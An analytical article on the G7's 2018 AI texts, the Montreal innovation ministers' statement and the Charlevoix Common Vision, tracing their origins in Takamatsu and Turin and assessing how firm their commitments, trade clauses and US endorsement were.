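# The G7's 2018 texts on artificial intelligence: the Montreal ministers' statement and the Charlevoix Common Vision

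## How artificial intelligence reached the G7 agenda

In 2018 the Group of Seven (G7), an informal group of wealthy democracies, adopted two texts on artificial intelligence (AI). Its innovation ministers issued the G7 Innovation Ministers' Statement on Artificial Intelligence in Montreal on 28 March, and its leaders issued the Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence at their summit in Quebec on 9 June. Canada held the group's presidency that year and hosted both meetings, as well as a conference on AI in Montreal on 6 December that the ministers had decided on in March. Both texts use the phrase "human-centric AI", which roughly means AI developed with human interests, rights and values in mind, but neither text defines it. The phrase came from a ministers' meeting in Italy in 2017, and the debate behind it came from a meeting in Japan in 2016.

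### The group and its texts

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union takes part. Six of these countries held the first summit at Rambouillet in France in 1975, after the first oil crisis, and Canada joined a year later. The group has no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members, as the French Foreign Ministry notes in *France's action in the G7* (2025). One country holds the presidency for each calendar year and does the work of a secretariat. It hosts the summit, organises the ministers' meetings and provides the resources.

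The country that holds the G7 presidency "sets the agenda for the year", as the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2017) put it shortly before Canada's turn. Ministers and the leaders' personal envoys, known as sherpas, then do much of the bargaining before the leaders arrive (Council on Foreign Relations, *What Does the G7 Do?*). A subject can therefore move up the agenda quickly if the host cares about it, and drop off just as quickly if the next host does not.

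The meetings produce several kinds of text, which differ in authority. The leaders agree the main one, the communiqué, by consensus, and it covers the summit's whole agenda. They can also release separate declarations on single subjects, such as the Common Vision. Kirton (2018), in *A Summit of Significant Success at G7 Charlevoix 2018*, counted a communiqué of 28 paragraphs and seven further "commitments", which Canada released separately to draw attention to them. The same leaders endorse both kinds of text. Warren and Koch (2025), in *G7/8 Documents by Type, 1975–2024*, class every text that the leaders negotiated and agreed at a summit as a communiqué. The summits of 2025 and 2026 ended with joint statements on particular subjects and no communiqué.

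A ministers' statement carries less authority than a leaders' statement. Ministers answer for their own portfolios, and their leaders remain free to adopt, change or ignore the result. A chair's summary carries even less authority, and by Warren and Koch's definition the host may include views in it that the other participants did not share. The Montreal statement is a joint text, although Canada published it as Annex B to the G7's *Chairs' summary* (2018). The annex is written in the voice of "the Innovation Ministers of the G7", and the Government of Canada's news release from the meeting, *G7 Employment and Innovation Ministers prepare for jobs of the future* (2018), lists it among the things the ministers agreed on.

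None of these texts is legally binding. The German Federal Ministry of Health acknowledges this in *The Group of Seven*, but adds that G7 decisions still have considerable political impact because of the members' combined weight and because other countries look to them. According to the German research-cooperation office Internationales Büro, carrying out the decisions is mainly a national responsibility. A government that agrees to a G7 text therefore makes a public commitment and risks some of its reputation if it breaks it. Because the Charlevoix communiqué created no legal obligation, President Donald Trump could tell US representatives by tweet not to endorse it, which he did in June 2018, about two hours after it appeared.

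The verbs matter because a government can be held only to the wording. Researchers at the University of Toronto have graded G7 members every year since 1996 on whether they keep their summit promises, and the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) contains their rules for deciding what counts as a promise. A commitment has to be collective, forward-looking, politically binding and precise enough to measure. "Commit", "agree", "endorse" and "pledge" normally qualify, "encourage" and "support" depend on the context, and "welcome" and "urge" generally fail. The manual also contains an argument that leaders must intend to comply, since their governments spend so much time negotiating the text. That seems generous, because governments also negotiate wording in order to promise less.

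### Takamatsu, April 2016

Japan hosted the G7's ministers for information and communications technology (ICT) in Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April 2016, their first meeting in 21 years. Sanae Takaichi, then Japan's minister of internal affairs and communications, chaired the meeting and raised the subject of AI.

Beforehand, The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016) reported that the government wanted international rules "with which AI developers will have to comply". The Japan Times (2016) described a less ambitious plan of eight basic principles and a call for deeper discussion involving bodies such as the Paris-based intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

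The softer plan is the one Takaichi presented. Delegates received a single page from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, with eight principles for research on AI systems that run over networks:

- transparency, so that people can explain and verify what a system does;
- user assistance, including real opportunities for users to choose;
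- controllability by humans;
- security, in the sense of a robust and dependable system;
- safety, so that the system does not endanger anyone's life or body;
- privacy, for users and third parties alike;
- ethics, which here means that researchers respect human dignity and individual autonomy;
- accountability of researchers and developers to users and others with a stake.

The extent of the other ministers' support for Takaichi's proposal is less clear than later accounts imply. *Towards AI Network Society* (Tsuchiya, 2018), a set of slides from the Japanese ministry, reported that the participating countries agreed to her proposal that the G7 lead international discussions with a "non-regulatory and non-binding" framework in mind. The Japan Times reported at the time that Takaichi claimed only general support for further discussion. The ministry's own summary, *Results of G-7 Ministerial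 Conference on Information and Communications Technology in Takamatsu* (2016), states that "the G-7 ICT ministers agreed" on the free flow of data, but on AI it states only that "Japan proposed". According to the ministry's transcript of the closing press conference, *Joint Press Conference* (2016), Britain's minister, Edward Vaizey, called Japan's approach "very sensible" and offered to help refine the principles, which fell short of adopting them.

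The declaration that the ministers adopted does not include the eight principles. It mentions AI once, in a list with the Internet of Things, big data, 5G and robotics (G7, 2016). The ministers reaffirmed their commitment to encouraging research on such technologies, and planned to take the "broader societal and economic implications" into account in their policies. By the Toronto researchers' test, the commitment to encourage research is firmer than the plan to consider the implications, so the G7 bound itself in 2016 only to promoting AI. Any follow-up was to be "at the Presidency's discretion".

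Two other clauses in the declaration reappeared in Turin and then in the Montreal statement, though neither concerned AI in 2016. In the first, the ministers opposed unjustifiable data localization requirements, which are rules that data must stay inside the country that makes the rule. In the second, they opposed general policies that make a company hand over the source code of mass-market software before it can sell in a country.

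The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, sees a much more direct link between Takamatsu and later rules. Its *G7 and Artificial Intelligence* credits Prime Minister Shinzo Abe with standards that "became the OECD AI Principles". The OECD attended at Takamatsu as an observer, and in October 2017 it held a conference on AI in Paris with the Japanese ministry. These contacts are good evidence of influence, but they do not establish that one list became the other, because several groups could have reached principles such as transparency, safety and accountability separately.

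### Turin, September 2017

Italy kept AI on the G7 agenda at the ICT and industry ministers' meeting it hosted in Turin on 26 September 2017. The meeting was mostly about the "Next Production Revolution", a label for the combined effect of digital technology, new materials and new processes on industry. The resulting Torino Declaration (G7, 2017) has one paragraph on AI, in which the ministers wrote that they shared a "vision of human-centric A.I." as a force for innovation and for growth of the digital economy.

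Of the G7 texts leading to Montreal, the Turin declaration is the first to use the phrase, which does not occur in Japan's eight principles or the Takamatsu declaration. Two similar expressions were already in use. In May 2017 the G7 leaders had adopted a "People-Centred Action Plan" on innovation, skills and labour at Taormina. In July a Japanese expert group had finished draft guidelines for AI developers, whose first basic philosophy, according to Tsuchiya's slides, was to achieve "a human-centered society". The Turin ministers cited both the plan and the guidelines, so either could be the source. In Japan's draft, however, the adjective described the society to be achieved, while at Turin it described the technology.

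The ministers developed the idea in Annex 2, *G7 Multistakeholder Exchange on Human Centric AI for Our Societies*. ("Multistakeholder" means that companies, researchers and civil society groups take part as well as governments.) There the G7 (2017) came closest to explaining the phrase: countries should take a human-centric approach to AI, one that is "in harmony with our laws, our policies and our values". The ministers then acknowledged the importance of four things:

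1. that policy-makers, industry and civil society thoroughly research and understand the economic, ethical, cultural, regulatory and legal issues around AI;
2. noting the discussions already under way among stakeholders, on subjects from growth, jobs and productivity to accountability, transparency, privacy, cybersecurity and safety;
3. exploring multistakeholder approaches to the policy and regulatory questions, with both technical and societal considerations in view;
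4. understanding better how society can realise AI's potential fully and equitably, and how present and future workers will acquire the skills to work with it.

All four items are about learning and talking. In the second, the ministers only acknowledge the importance of noting discussions, which commits their governments to very little. The annex ends with the ministers looking forward to more dialogue and a better understanding of AI cooperation, "supported by the OECD". This gave the OECD a recognised role in the work, but no task, product or deadline.

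The ministers did not set a programme of their own either. They named no working group and no date for the "exchange" in the annex's title, and they referred to Canada's coming presidency only in general terms, at the end of the main declaration. They were more specific on other subjects in the same declaration, where they reaffirmed a goal of bringing 1.5 billion new users online by 2020 and annexed a set of "Actions" on cybersecurity for businesses. Perhaps AI was too new to them for targets. The closest thing to a promise in Annex 2 is that the G7 "will play our role" in keeping up an informed dialogue, which is so vague that it would be hard to show a government had broken it.

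The Torino Declaration also lists fourteen principles for the digital economy. They include respect for privacy, the free flow of information, and clauses on data localization and source code taken almost word for word from Takamatsu. They applied to digital trade generally, and the ministers did not connect them with human-centric AI until Montreal.

### Canada and the jobs of the future

Canada announced its five themes on 14 December 2017: growth that works for everyone; jobs of the future; gender equality and women's empowerment; climate change, oceans and clean energy; and a more peaceful and secure world. AI came in under the second theme, as one of several technologies that would change what people do for a living. In April 2018, Trudeau told a business audience that Canada had chosen the themes because they reflected the new challenges facing businesses and workers (Trudeau, 2018,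 *Prime Minister Trudeau delivers remarks at the Business 7 Summit*).

The Government of Canada's *G7 public engagement paper* on the jobs theme lists AI with advanced robotics, 3D printing, synthetic biology and clean technologies as sources of growth and disruption. The government asked the public about retraining, safety nets, talent and women's participation in the workforce, but not about privacy, accountability or the safety of AI systems, all of which the Turin ministers had at least mentioned.

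Gender equality was one of the year's five themes and was also part of the other four. Canada committed to including gender-based analysis in every ministerial meeting, and in January 2018 Trudeau announced a Gender Equality Advisory Council (2018) to ensure that such analysis was applied across all the year's themes and outcomes. Council members took part in the Montreal meeting. This kept steady attention on who gets to work in AI and who benefits from it.

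Canada was also promoting AI at home. At the Montreal meeting the government announced up to 500 student work placements in AI over three years, at a cost of 3 million Canadian dollars, or about 6,000 dollars each. It offered employers a larger subsidy for placing women and students from other underrepresented groups, up to 70 per cent of wages to a maximum of 7,000 dollars. Navdeep Bains, the innovation minister, spoke of "historic investments" in science and technology and called Canada a world leader in AI. The government saw AI as a national strength, so it had reason to want AI on the G7 agenda and to present it as an opportunity.

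Because AI belonged to the jobs theme, it went to the ministers for employment and innovation, who met jointly in Montreal on 27 and 28 March 2018. In Italy, the employment ministers had met separately, later in the same week as the innovation ministers. Automation dominated the advance coverage. paNOW's *G7 labour ministers look to set plan for tech disruption in workforce* (2018) included an estimate that up to 15 per cent of jobs in the G7 could disappear over two decades. The Canadian government had also commissioned advice from ITIF, a technology think tank. ITIF's *How G7 Nations Can Support and Prepare for the Next Technology Wave* (2018) argued that governments should embrace the new technologies and help workers and communities adjust, without shielding businesses from innovative competitors.

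The innovation ministers' main background document, the OECD's *Transformative technologies and jobs of the future* (2018), was more careful. The OECD estimated that about 14 per cent of workers ran a high risk that automation would take over most of their present tasks within 15 years, and that another 30 per cent would see major changes in their tasks. Workers could lose most of their present tasks without losing their jobs, which the headline figure does not make clear. The risk was high for 40 per cent of workers with only a lower secondary education, but for fewer than 5 per cent of those with a degree. The OECD also warned that people often overestimate the short-run effects of new technology, and that digital tools had yet to produce stronger productivity growth across whole economies.

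In its report, the OECD named four challenges that the G7 could work on together: "developing a common approach to artificial intelligence", getting the most from new technologies and data, making innovation inclusive, and preparing for the jobs of the future. AI thus reached the ministers as a subject in its own right and not only as part of the discussion of jobs. The OECD also wrote that the Turin ministers had "committed to" a multistakeholder exchange and agreed to go on leading the effort towards socially beneficial AI, which is firmer than anything in Annex 2. Annex 2 named the OECD as a supporter, so the OECD had some interest in the stronger reading.

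In Montreal the two groups of ministers exchanged views and then divided the work. The employment ministers set up a task force on the future of work. The innovation ministers took up AI, adopted the statement in Annex B, and decided to hold a multistakeholder conference on AI, which Canada would host in the autumn.

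## The Montreal ministers' statement of March 2018

The statement in Annex B fills less than four pages. It has an introduction and a preamble, followed by three aims, six things that G7 members "will endeavor to" do, and three next steps. The verbs get firmer towards the end. The ministers mostly "recognize" and "endorse" in the aims, "endeavor" in the list of six, and write that they "decided" something only in the next steps.

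### How the ministers described AI

The G7 ministers called AI "a set of complex and powerful technologies" that would touch or transform every sector, but they did not define it. They expected substantial gains in productivity and saw AI as a possible new source of growth, especially for countries with ageing populations. The only difficulty they mentioned in the introduction was that the demand for skills would change, and in response they recommended "thoughtful investments" in entrepreneurship, education and the labour market.

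A footnote to the passage on skills cites *The Talented Mr. Robot* (2016) by the Brookfield Institute for Innovation + Entrepreneurship (BII+E), a Canadian research institute. BII+E applied two studies of American occupations to Canadian data. It estimated that existing technology could automate nearly 42 per cent of work activities in Canada, but fewer than 1 per cent of jobs entirely. On the page the ministers cited, BII+E recommended education and training because the jobs least at risk require the most schooling. This supports the point about skills, though only for Canada, and is not evidence for the productivity gains.

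In the preamble, the ministers listed the earlier texts they were relying on, including the Turin annex on human-centric AI. They credited Takamatsu only with starting a "debate". They described human-centric AI as a vision that "requires care in the development and deployment of this promising technology". This was the closest they ever came to explaining the term, and they did not specify what care means or who should take it.

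### Growth and the trade clause

The ministers' first aim was to support economic growth from AI innovation. They wrote that AI was expected to generate trillions of dollars a year for the world economy "by as early as 2030", and cited *Sizing the prize* (2017), a report for business leaders by the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). PwC estimated that AI could add up to 15.7 trillion US dollars to world output in 2030. Of this, 6.6 trillion would come from higher productivity and 9.1 trillion from effects on consumption, as people bought better and more personalised products.

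PwC warned against treating the figure as a growth forecast, because trade policy, financial crises or other shocks could cancel out the effect, and some of AI's contribution might only keep growth at its historical average. The ministers left out this warning. They also wrote that "market-led AI innovations" would benefit all their countries, without mentioning that PwC expected the largest gain, 7 trillion dollars, to go to China, which is not in the G7.

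To secure the gains, the ministers wanted policies that encourage entrepreneurship, prepare people for changes in society and the labour market, and keep markets open and fair. The last of these includes the trade clause, which has two parts:

- opposition to "unjustifiable" data localization requirements, a test that makes allowance for "legitimate public policy objectives";
- opposition to "generally applicable policies" under which a company must hand over the source code of mass-market software, or give access to it, before it can sell in a country. Here the ministers recognised governments' "legitimate interest" in assessing the security of the products.

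Both parts leave governments a lot of discretion. A government can keep a localization rule if it can justify it by a legitimate public purpose, and the ministers did not say who would judge that. The source code part covers only general rules that demand the code of mass-market software as a condition of market access. On this wording, a regulator could still ask for the code of a company it was investigating, and a ministry could ask for the code of a custom-made system it was buying.

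The wording was familiar from Takamatsu and Turin, and the G7 leaders had adopted a nearly identical version in their 2016 principles on cyberspace. In Montreal the ministers made it part of their approach to getting growth from AI. Japan may have cared about it most, since only Japan mentioned data localization and source code in Annex C, a companion statement on innovation in which members listed their own policies. Japan left out the exceptions.

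The ministers did not discuss how the clause fits with their call for accountability in the next paragraph. A government might want to inspect an AI system to check it for bias or explain a bad decision, but the clause recognises only security as a reason for inspecting source code. The conflict is limited, because the clause concerns only market access and much of what a machine-learning system does depends on its training data rather than its source code.

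### Trust, adoption and inclusivity

The second aim was "increasing trust in and adoption of AI", both of which the ministers called "necessary ingredients for economic growth". The third was to promote inclusivity in how people develop and deploy AI. They called inclusivity "critical to ensuring broad public support for AI adoption". The ministers implied that people will not support AI that leaves them out or use AI they distrust, and that they will get no growth from AI unless they use it.

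This argument is plausible, though the ministers gave no evidence for it. It makes safety mainly a means to growth. If people adopt a system without trusting it, as they often do with online services, the argument is no reason to make the system safer. Advertising can raise trust too, and the first measure on the ministers' list is education and public awareness "of the benefits of AI technologies". The ministers also gave some reasons that do not depend on growth. They called privacy "a fundamental value", and they wanted all members of society to benefit from AI.

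Most of the safety-related wording is in the paragraph on trust. The ministers "recognize" there that a multistakeholder approach can encourage trust and adoption. Besides public awareness and more women in the workforce, they included in that approach:

- promoting safe and reliable AI applications in the marketplace;
- considering the impacts on citizens early, including by respecting privacy;
- "mechanisms to ensure the accountability of AI systems";
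- industry-led processes for safety and vigilance in the design and implementation of AI systems;
- efforts to prevent harmful misuse of AI applications;
- guidance on when people should intervene in AI decisions, through initiatives, "notably those led by industry".

The ministers recognised that the items could help but did not promise them. The items are also vague about who has to do what. Japan's proposal at Takamatsu had made researchers and developers accountable to users and others, whereas the Montreal ministers wrote of the accountability "of AI systems" and named no person or company as accountable for them. They gave no example of misuse and made nobody responsible for preventing it. They supported initiatives to promote guidance on human intervention, which is much weaker than a rule that a person must be able to overrule a machine.

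On inclusivity, the ministers used a stronger verb, "endorse", but applied it to efforts by others, again "notably those led by industry", to bring companies, governments, academics and civil society together. They named specific groups, including women, LGBTQ people, ethnic and religious groups, people with disabilities, seniors, youth and indigenous people. They expected such engagement to produce "more representative and useful AI systems".

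### What members "will endeavor to" do

The list of six is the nearest thing in the statement to a programme. The G7 members would endeavour to:

1. invest in basic and early applied research, and support AI entrepreneurship and workers' readiness for automation, through means such as academic exchanges, lifelong learning, access to capital and the removal of "unjustifiable administrative and regulatory barriers";
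2. continue to encourage research, including on ethics, bias in datasets, bias that people experience when they interact with AI systems, and automated decision-making, and promote dialogue on the results;
3. support efforts to tell the public about the benefits and "broader implications" of AI;
4. continue to advance suitable technical and ethical approaches by safeguarding privacy, investing in cybersecurity and in the enforcement of privacy law, telling people how existing law covers their data, and promoting safety research by industry;
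5. support the free flow of information by sharing good practice on access to government data, improve the quality of datasets, and promote international cooperation on data;
6. disseminate the statement around the world.

"Endeavor" weakens all of these commitments, since a government that tried and failed would still have kept them. Among the verbs that follow it, "invest" and "disseminate" describe actions that an outsider could check, although the statement gives no sum, date or baseline for investment. "Encourage", "support" and "promote" are much less demanding, and under "continue to" a government could count what it was already doing.

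The statement's most concrete protection for citizens is the investment in enforcing existing privacy law and publicising enforcement decisions. The ministers proposed no new law for AI. Their wording on bias is specific for its time, because it separates bias in the data from bias that users meet in practice. However, they undertook only to encourage research on bias, not to correct biased systems or keep them out of public services.

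Across the aims and the list of six, the ministers gave industry five tasks, either alone or in the lead:

- processes for safety in design;
- guidance on human intervention;
- engagement with other groups in society;
- research on safety, assurance and data quality;
- voluntary international technical standards.

The wording on standards is almost unchanged from Turin. Governments kept responsibility for funding research, enforcing privacy law and opening public data. Companies know their systems best, which is a good reason to involve them, but the ministers described no way for outsiders to check how well companies carried out the safety tasks.

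### The three next steps

The ministers "decided to" do three things:

- "further the efforts and objectives of this Statement";
- facilitate multistakeholder dialogue and collaboration on AI to inform later policy discussions by G7 governments, with the OECD supporting them "in its multistakeholder convener role";
- convene a multistakeholder conference on AI in the fall of 2018, with Canada as host and a "time-limited innovation working group" in support.

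The conference is the only firm and checkable promise in the statement, because only it has a host and a date. The ministers wanted participants to discuss how to harness AI's "positive transformational potential" for inclusive and sustainable growth. In their summary of the meeting, the chairs described a wider agenda that included legal, social and ethical issues. They also wrote that Canada would set up the working group to prepare the conference and advance the statement's objectives. Neither text specifies the group's members, budget or end date.

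The English and French versions differ in two places. The results of the multistakeholder exchanges "may" feature at the conference in the English version, but will ("seront présentés") in the official French text (G7, 2018). The French version also omits the word "unjustifiable" before the administrative and regulatory barriers that members would try to remove, so it reads as a call to remove such barriers in general. Both differences are probably translation mistakes, but anyone checking whether a government had kept to the text would need to know which version they were reading.

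### What the technology industry had asked for

ITI's *2018 G7 “Preparing for Jobs of the Future” Ministerial Meeting Recommended Outcomes* (2018) dates from the same month. ITI, the Information Technology Industry Council, is an American trade association, separate from the think tank ITIF. ITI asked the G7 to promote growth and innovation in AI, coordinate international investment in AI research and education, and help workers become more flexible. It warned the G7 against "getting ahead of domestic policymaking". It wanted regulatory approaches that protect consumers from "actual harms", arguing that "speculative regulation can chill innovation and further development".

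Like ITI, the ministers put growth first, favoured spending on research and skills, wanted government and business to work together, and proposed no new regulation of AI. They offered less on investment than ITI wanted, since they would invest and share good practice but did not promise to coordinate their spending.

The ministers went further than ITI on the risks. ITI's recommendations contain nothing on privacy, bias, accountability, misuse, human intervention or underrepresented groups. The ministers also wanted "early considerations to impacts on citizens", which would come sooner than waiting for actual harm. The two positions are compatible, because a government can study an impact early and regulate it later or not at all.

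The trade clause has no counterpart in ITI's recommendations, but it does have one in an industry list, *Global Industry Association Recommended Outcomes for G7 2017* (2017), published by the European trade association DIGITALEUROPE. The list's version is broader, covering algorithms and encryption keys as well as source code and allowing only "narrowly-tailored" exceptions to the free flow of data. The G7 had opposed both practices since 2016, and DIGITALEUROPE cited the G7's own texts of that year, so the resemblance does not show that the ministers copied industry. The statement also resembles ITI's recommendations on skills, but the OECD was urging governments to invest in skills too, so the ministers did not need a trade association to suggest it.

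### How the ministers presented it

Before the meeting, Germany's representative, Matthias Machnig, spoke of keeping a competitive edge but also of the need to discuss AI's limits, ethics and data protection, according to the German Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy (2018). The Canadian hosts talked more about work. Bains told reporters that innovation must benefit "the many, not just the few", as Ross Marowits of The Canadian Press reported. The National Observer quoted Patty Hajdu, the employment minister, on ending harassment of women at work.

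In its news release, the Government of Canada described the AI statement as a means "to continue advancing towards a common vision", which implies that the ministers did not yet have one. Jean-Yves Duclos, Canada's social development minister, made the statement sound more finished at the closing press conference. AFP's *G7 nations agree on a 'common vision' for AI* (2018) quoted him as announcing "some common approaches to artificial intelligence and a list of best practices". Annex B has no such list, and Duclos may have been thinking of the national examples in Annex C. The leaders titled their own text "Common Vision" in June.

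Christopher Wylie, a Canadian data expert, had recently alleged that Cambridge Analytica, a British firm linked to Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. The Red Deer Advocate reported that the Trudeau government was under pressure to do more to protect online privacy. Duclos acknowledged that people at the G7 meeting shared these concerns. He warned that the concentration of information could lead to "loss of control and loss of ownership of personal data", and said that governments had to protect privacy while getting the most from AI.

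The statement does not clearly reflect the affair. The ministers did not mention Facebook, elections or political advertising, and they took the phrase about privacy as a fundamental value from the Turin declaration of six months earlier.

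## The Charlevoix Common Vision of June 2018

Ten weeks after Montreal, the G7 leaders met at La Malbaie, in the Charlevoix region of Quebec, and issued the *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). It has two introductory paragraphs and twelve numbered commitments, and is about half as long as the ministers' statement. It was a small part of the summit's output. Kirton (2018), in *A G7 Summit of Significant Success at Charlevoix 2018*, found 315 commitments in the leaders' documents. Of these, 92 concerned the environment, 71 gender and 23 information and communications technologies, the category that includes AI.

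The introduction is mostly about the good that AI could do. The leaders hoped it would help with goals such as feeding a growing population, improving health, achieving gender equality and "countering harmful bias". They also hoped it would help to safeguard human rights, whereas the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), issued two days earlier, describes human-centric AI as "grounded in human rights".

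The leaders also credited the ministers with recognising that beneficial AI depends on "a predictable and stable policy environment". The ministers had more narrowly described "predictability in commercial relations" as a benefit of their approach to markets and trade, and had not claimed that trust or gender equality depended on it.

### The twelve commitments

By subject, and with the leaders' own numbering in brackets, the G7 governments committed to:

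- on privacy and security, advance suitable technical and ethical approaches to AI by safeguarding privacy, investing in cybersecurity and promoting safety research by industry (1); encourage initiatives to improve digital security, including voluntary codes of conduct (10); and ensure that the design and use of AI respect the privacy rules that apply (11);
- on research and trust, promote investment in research that generates public trust, and encourage industry to deal with accountability, liability, safety, bias and misuse as it develops AI (2); facilitate multistakeholder dialogue (5); and support efforts to promote trust, safety and transparency (6);
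- on skills and work, support lifelong learning and exchange information on training for AI skills (3); and promote retraining and other policies that help people into new jobs (8);
- on women and underrepresented groups, support and involve them at every stage of AI development (4); and encourage investment that creates opportunities for everyone, especially unpaid caregivers (9);
- on business adoption, promote the use of AI by companies, in particular smaller ones and those outside the technology sector (7);
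- on trade, support open and fair markets and the free flow of information (12).

The Common Vision replaces the ministers' "will endeavor to" with "commit to", which makes its list look firmer than the one from Montreal. But most of the commitments then use a weak verb such as "promote" or "support", and commitment 1 keeps the ministers' qualifier, with the leaders committing to "endeavour to promote" human-centric AI.

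Commitment 11 is the strongest, because in it the leaders commit to "ensure" a result. In March the ministers had only recognised that respect for privacy and data protection rules could encourage trust. However, the leaders referred to "applicable" rules, which companies and public bodies already have to follow, so the commitment requires little in a country with weak rules.

The leaders set no dates, budgets or targets for any of the twelve commitments. They did not mention the conference that the ministers had promised for the autumn.

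### How the wording changed after Montreal

Commitment 1 nearly copies the fourth item on the ministers' list. The leaders' one substantial addition was that governments would safeguard privacy "including through the development of appropriate legal regimes". The ministers had written only about enforcing and publicising existing privacy law, so this is the only place in either text where the G7 contemplated new law that would affect AI. The leaders also inserted "appropriate" before "enforcement", which a government could cite to defend enforcing its privacy law lightly.

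The table compares the two texts where they differ most.

| Subject | Montreal statement, March | Common Vision, June |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on human intervention in AI decisions | Initiatives, "notably those led by industry" | No reference to industry |
| Accountability | "Mechanisms to ensure the accountability of AI systems" | Industry to address "issues related to accountability" and liability |
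| Research funding | Governments "invest" | Governments "promote investment" |
| Regulatory barriers to AI | Remove "unjustifiable" ones | No mention |
| Unpaid caregivers | No mention | More support and options for them |
| Source code | Opposition to general disclosure rules for mass-market software, with an exception for security checks | "Source code disclosure", with no limit to mass-market software and no exception |
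| Forced technology transfer and intellectual property | No mention | Both added |
| Access to government data | Share good practice | No mention |
| OECD | Supports dialogue as a convener | No mention |

The leaders would "foster initiatives that promote safety and transparency, and provide guidance on human intervention". It is unclear whether the governments or the initiatives would provide the guidance. If the governments would, the change from the ministers' statement could be significant, because they would be taking over a task that the ministers had left largely to industry. If the initiatives would, companies could still run them and very little has changed.

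The leaders relied more on companies for accountability than the ministers had. They added liability, meaning who has to pay when a system causes harm. But the ministers had mentioned mechanisms for accountability, while the leaders only encouraged industry to address the "issues" as it invested in AI that supports growth.

The leaders strengthened the wording on women and made the wording on other groups less specific. They replaced the ministers' list of named groups with "underrepresented populations and marginalized individuals", and said they wanted women and these groups to be "creators, stakeholders, leaders and decision-makers". The passage on unpaid caregivers comes from the summit's wider work on gender equality. In the communiqué, the G7 (2018) also promised to recognise the value of unpaid care work. The leaders did not explain how investment in AI would help unpaid caregivers.

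The Charlevoix Common Vision differs most from the Montreal ministers' statement in its trade clause. Besides changing the source code wording, it drops the reference to "legitimate public policy objectives" as a reason for keeping data inside a country, although it still objects only to "unjustified" requirements to do so.

The leaders did not clearly forbid security checks, but they removed the assurance that such checks were acceptable. The new clause could be read to cover even these checks. However, the leaders presented source code disclosure as an example of "discriminatory trade practices", so a rule that applies equally to domestic and foreign companies arguably falls outside the clause. The word "unjustified" may apply to source code disclosure as well as data localization, and "addressing" a practice is milder than opposing it.

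The additions to the clause reflect the trade disputes of 2018. Ermert (2018), in *IP, AI, Health Commitments Mere Footnotes In Quarrel Between G6 And Trump*, called forced technology transfer one of the "US favourites" that the leaders adopted to reduce tensions. American diplomats used the term for Chinese licensing and administrative rules that make foreign companies share technology in exchange for market access. The United States had only recently raised the subject at the World Trade Organization. The leaders also objected to the practice in the communiqué.

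What the ministers had agreed still stood on subjects the Common Vision left out, and the leaders cited the Montreal statement as an authority. The OECD could still convene a dialogue, and governments could still share good practice on opening their data, but those plans had only the ministers' authority behind them.

### Whether the United States stood behind the text

President Trump left the summit on the morning of 9 June to fly to Singapore. That evening he tweeted from the plane that he had told US representatives "not to endorse the Communique". *Trump pulls out of joint G-7 statement, attacks Trudeau* (Lucey and Gillies, 2018) quotes both of his tweets about the summit. In them he complained of Canadian tariffs and of what Trudeau had told reporters about American tariffs, but he did not mention AI or any of the documents the leaders had issued alongside the communiqué.

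In paragraph 9 of the communiqué's French text, the G7 leaders wrote "nous souscrivons à la Vision commune", or "we endorse the Common Vision". If the United States no longer endorsed the communiqué, it no longer endorsed that sentence. However, the Common Vision does not depend on that sentence for its authority, because its own list of commitments begins "We, the Leaders of the G7, commit to".

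Two days after the tweets, Ermert attributed the AI commitments to "the G6 state leaders", meaning the G7 without the United States. Ermert reported no American objection to the AI text and seems to have treated Trump's tweet as covering everything the summit produced.

The United States and Japan declined to endorse another of the separate documents, the plastics charter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The G-7 Summit in Charlevoix, Canada* (2018). The Prime Minister of Canada (2018) therefore announced it as an agreement among five countries. In the same release, issued the day after the tweets, he wrote that G7 leaders had committed to a common vision for AI, without naming any exceptions. Canada wanted the summit to look successful, but since it was open about the split over plastics, it would probably have been open about one over AI.

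The trade clause also suggests that the United States had reason to be content with the text, though this evidence is weaker. The Congressional Research Service noted that other G7 members shared some of the American concern about Chinese trade practices, so they may have wanted the new wording too.

Kirton (2025) wrote that the leaders made their AI commitments "with Donald Trump fully on board". This is stronger than the evidence allows. *G7 AI Governance*, the paper in which the claim appears, argues that Canada led the world in governing AI. It cites nothing that Trump said or did about the AI text and does not mention the tweets. Kirton was more careful in July 2018, writing that Trump had neither repeated the tweet about the communiqué nor taken any known action to put it into effect. It is reasonable to conclude that the United States agreed to the Common Vision and is not known to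 have withdrawn from it, but this does not show how much Trump cared about it.

### The risks in the text, and Kirton's count

In the 2025 paper, Kirton counted 24 AI commitments at Charlevoix. Of these, 21 (88 per cent) "dealt with the risks" and eight promoted gender equality. An appendix itemises 23 of the 24, all from the Common Vision. The missing one may be the communiqué's sentence on AI. Kirton turned the Common Vision's twelve commitments into 23 by splitting those that contain several promises. For example, commitment 1 became five, and commitment 4 became three, one each for women, underrepresented populations and marginalised individuals.

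The gender figure is accurate, since each of the eight items Kirton marked refers to women, girls or gender equality. The share is higher under the leaders' own numbering, at six of twelve commitments.

The figure for risk is hard to reproduce, because Kirton did not mark which 21 items it covers. Eleven of the 23 deal with something that could go wrong with AI systems or with a safeguard against it:

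- the five parts of commitment 1, on privacy, security and safety research;
- the half of commitment 2 that covers accountability, bias and misuse;
- the three parts of commitment 6, on stereotypes, safety and human intervention;
- commitment 10 on digital security and commitment 11 on data protection.

Another seven items, from commitments 3, 4 and 8, concern people who might lose out at work or have no part in developing AI. If exclusion counts as a risk of AI, as it reasonably could, the total rises to 18. To reach 21, Kirton must have included three of the remaining five, none of which is mainly about a risk. They cover research that generates trust, dialogue on innovation, business use of AI, investment in new opportunities, and trade. About half of the Common Vision is about risks in the ordinary sense, so "88 per cent" makes the leaders sound much more worried than they do in the text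 itself.

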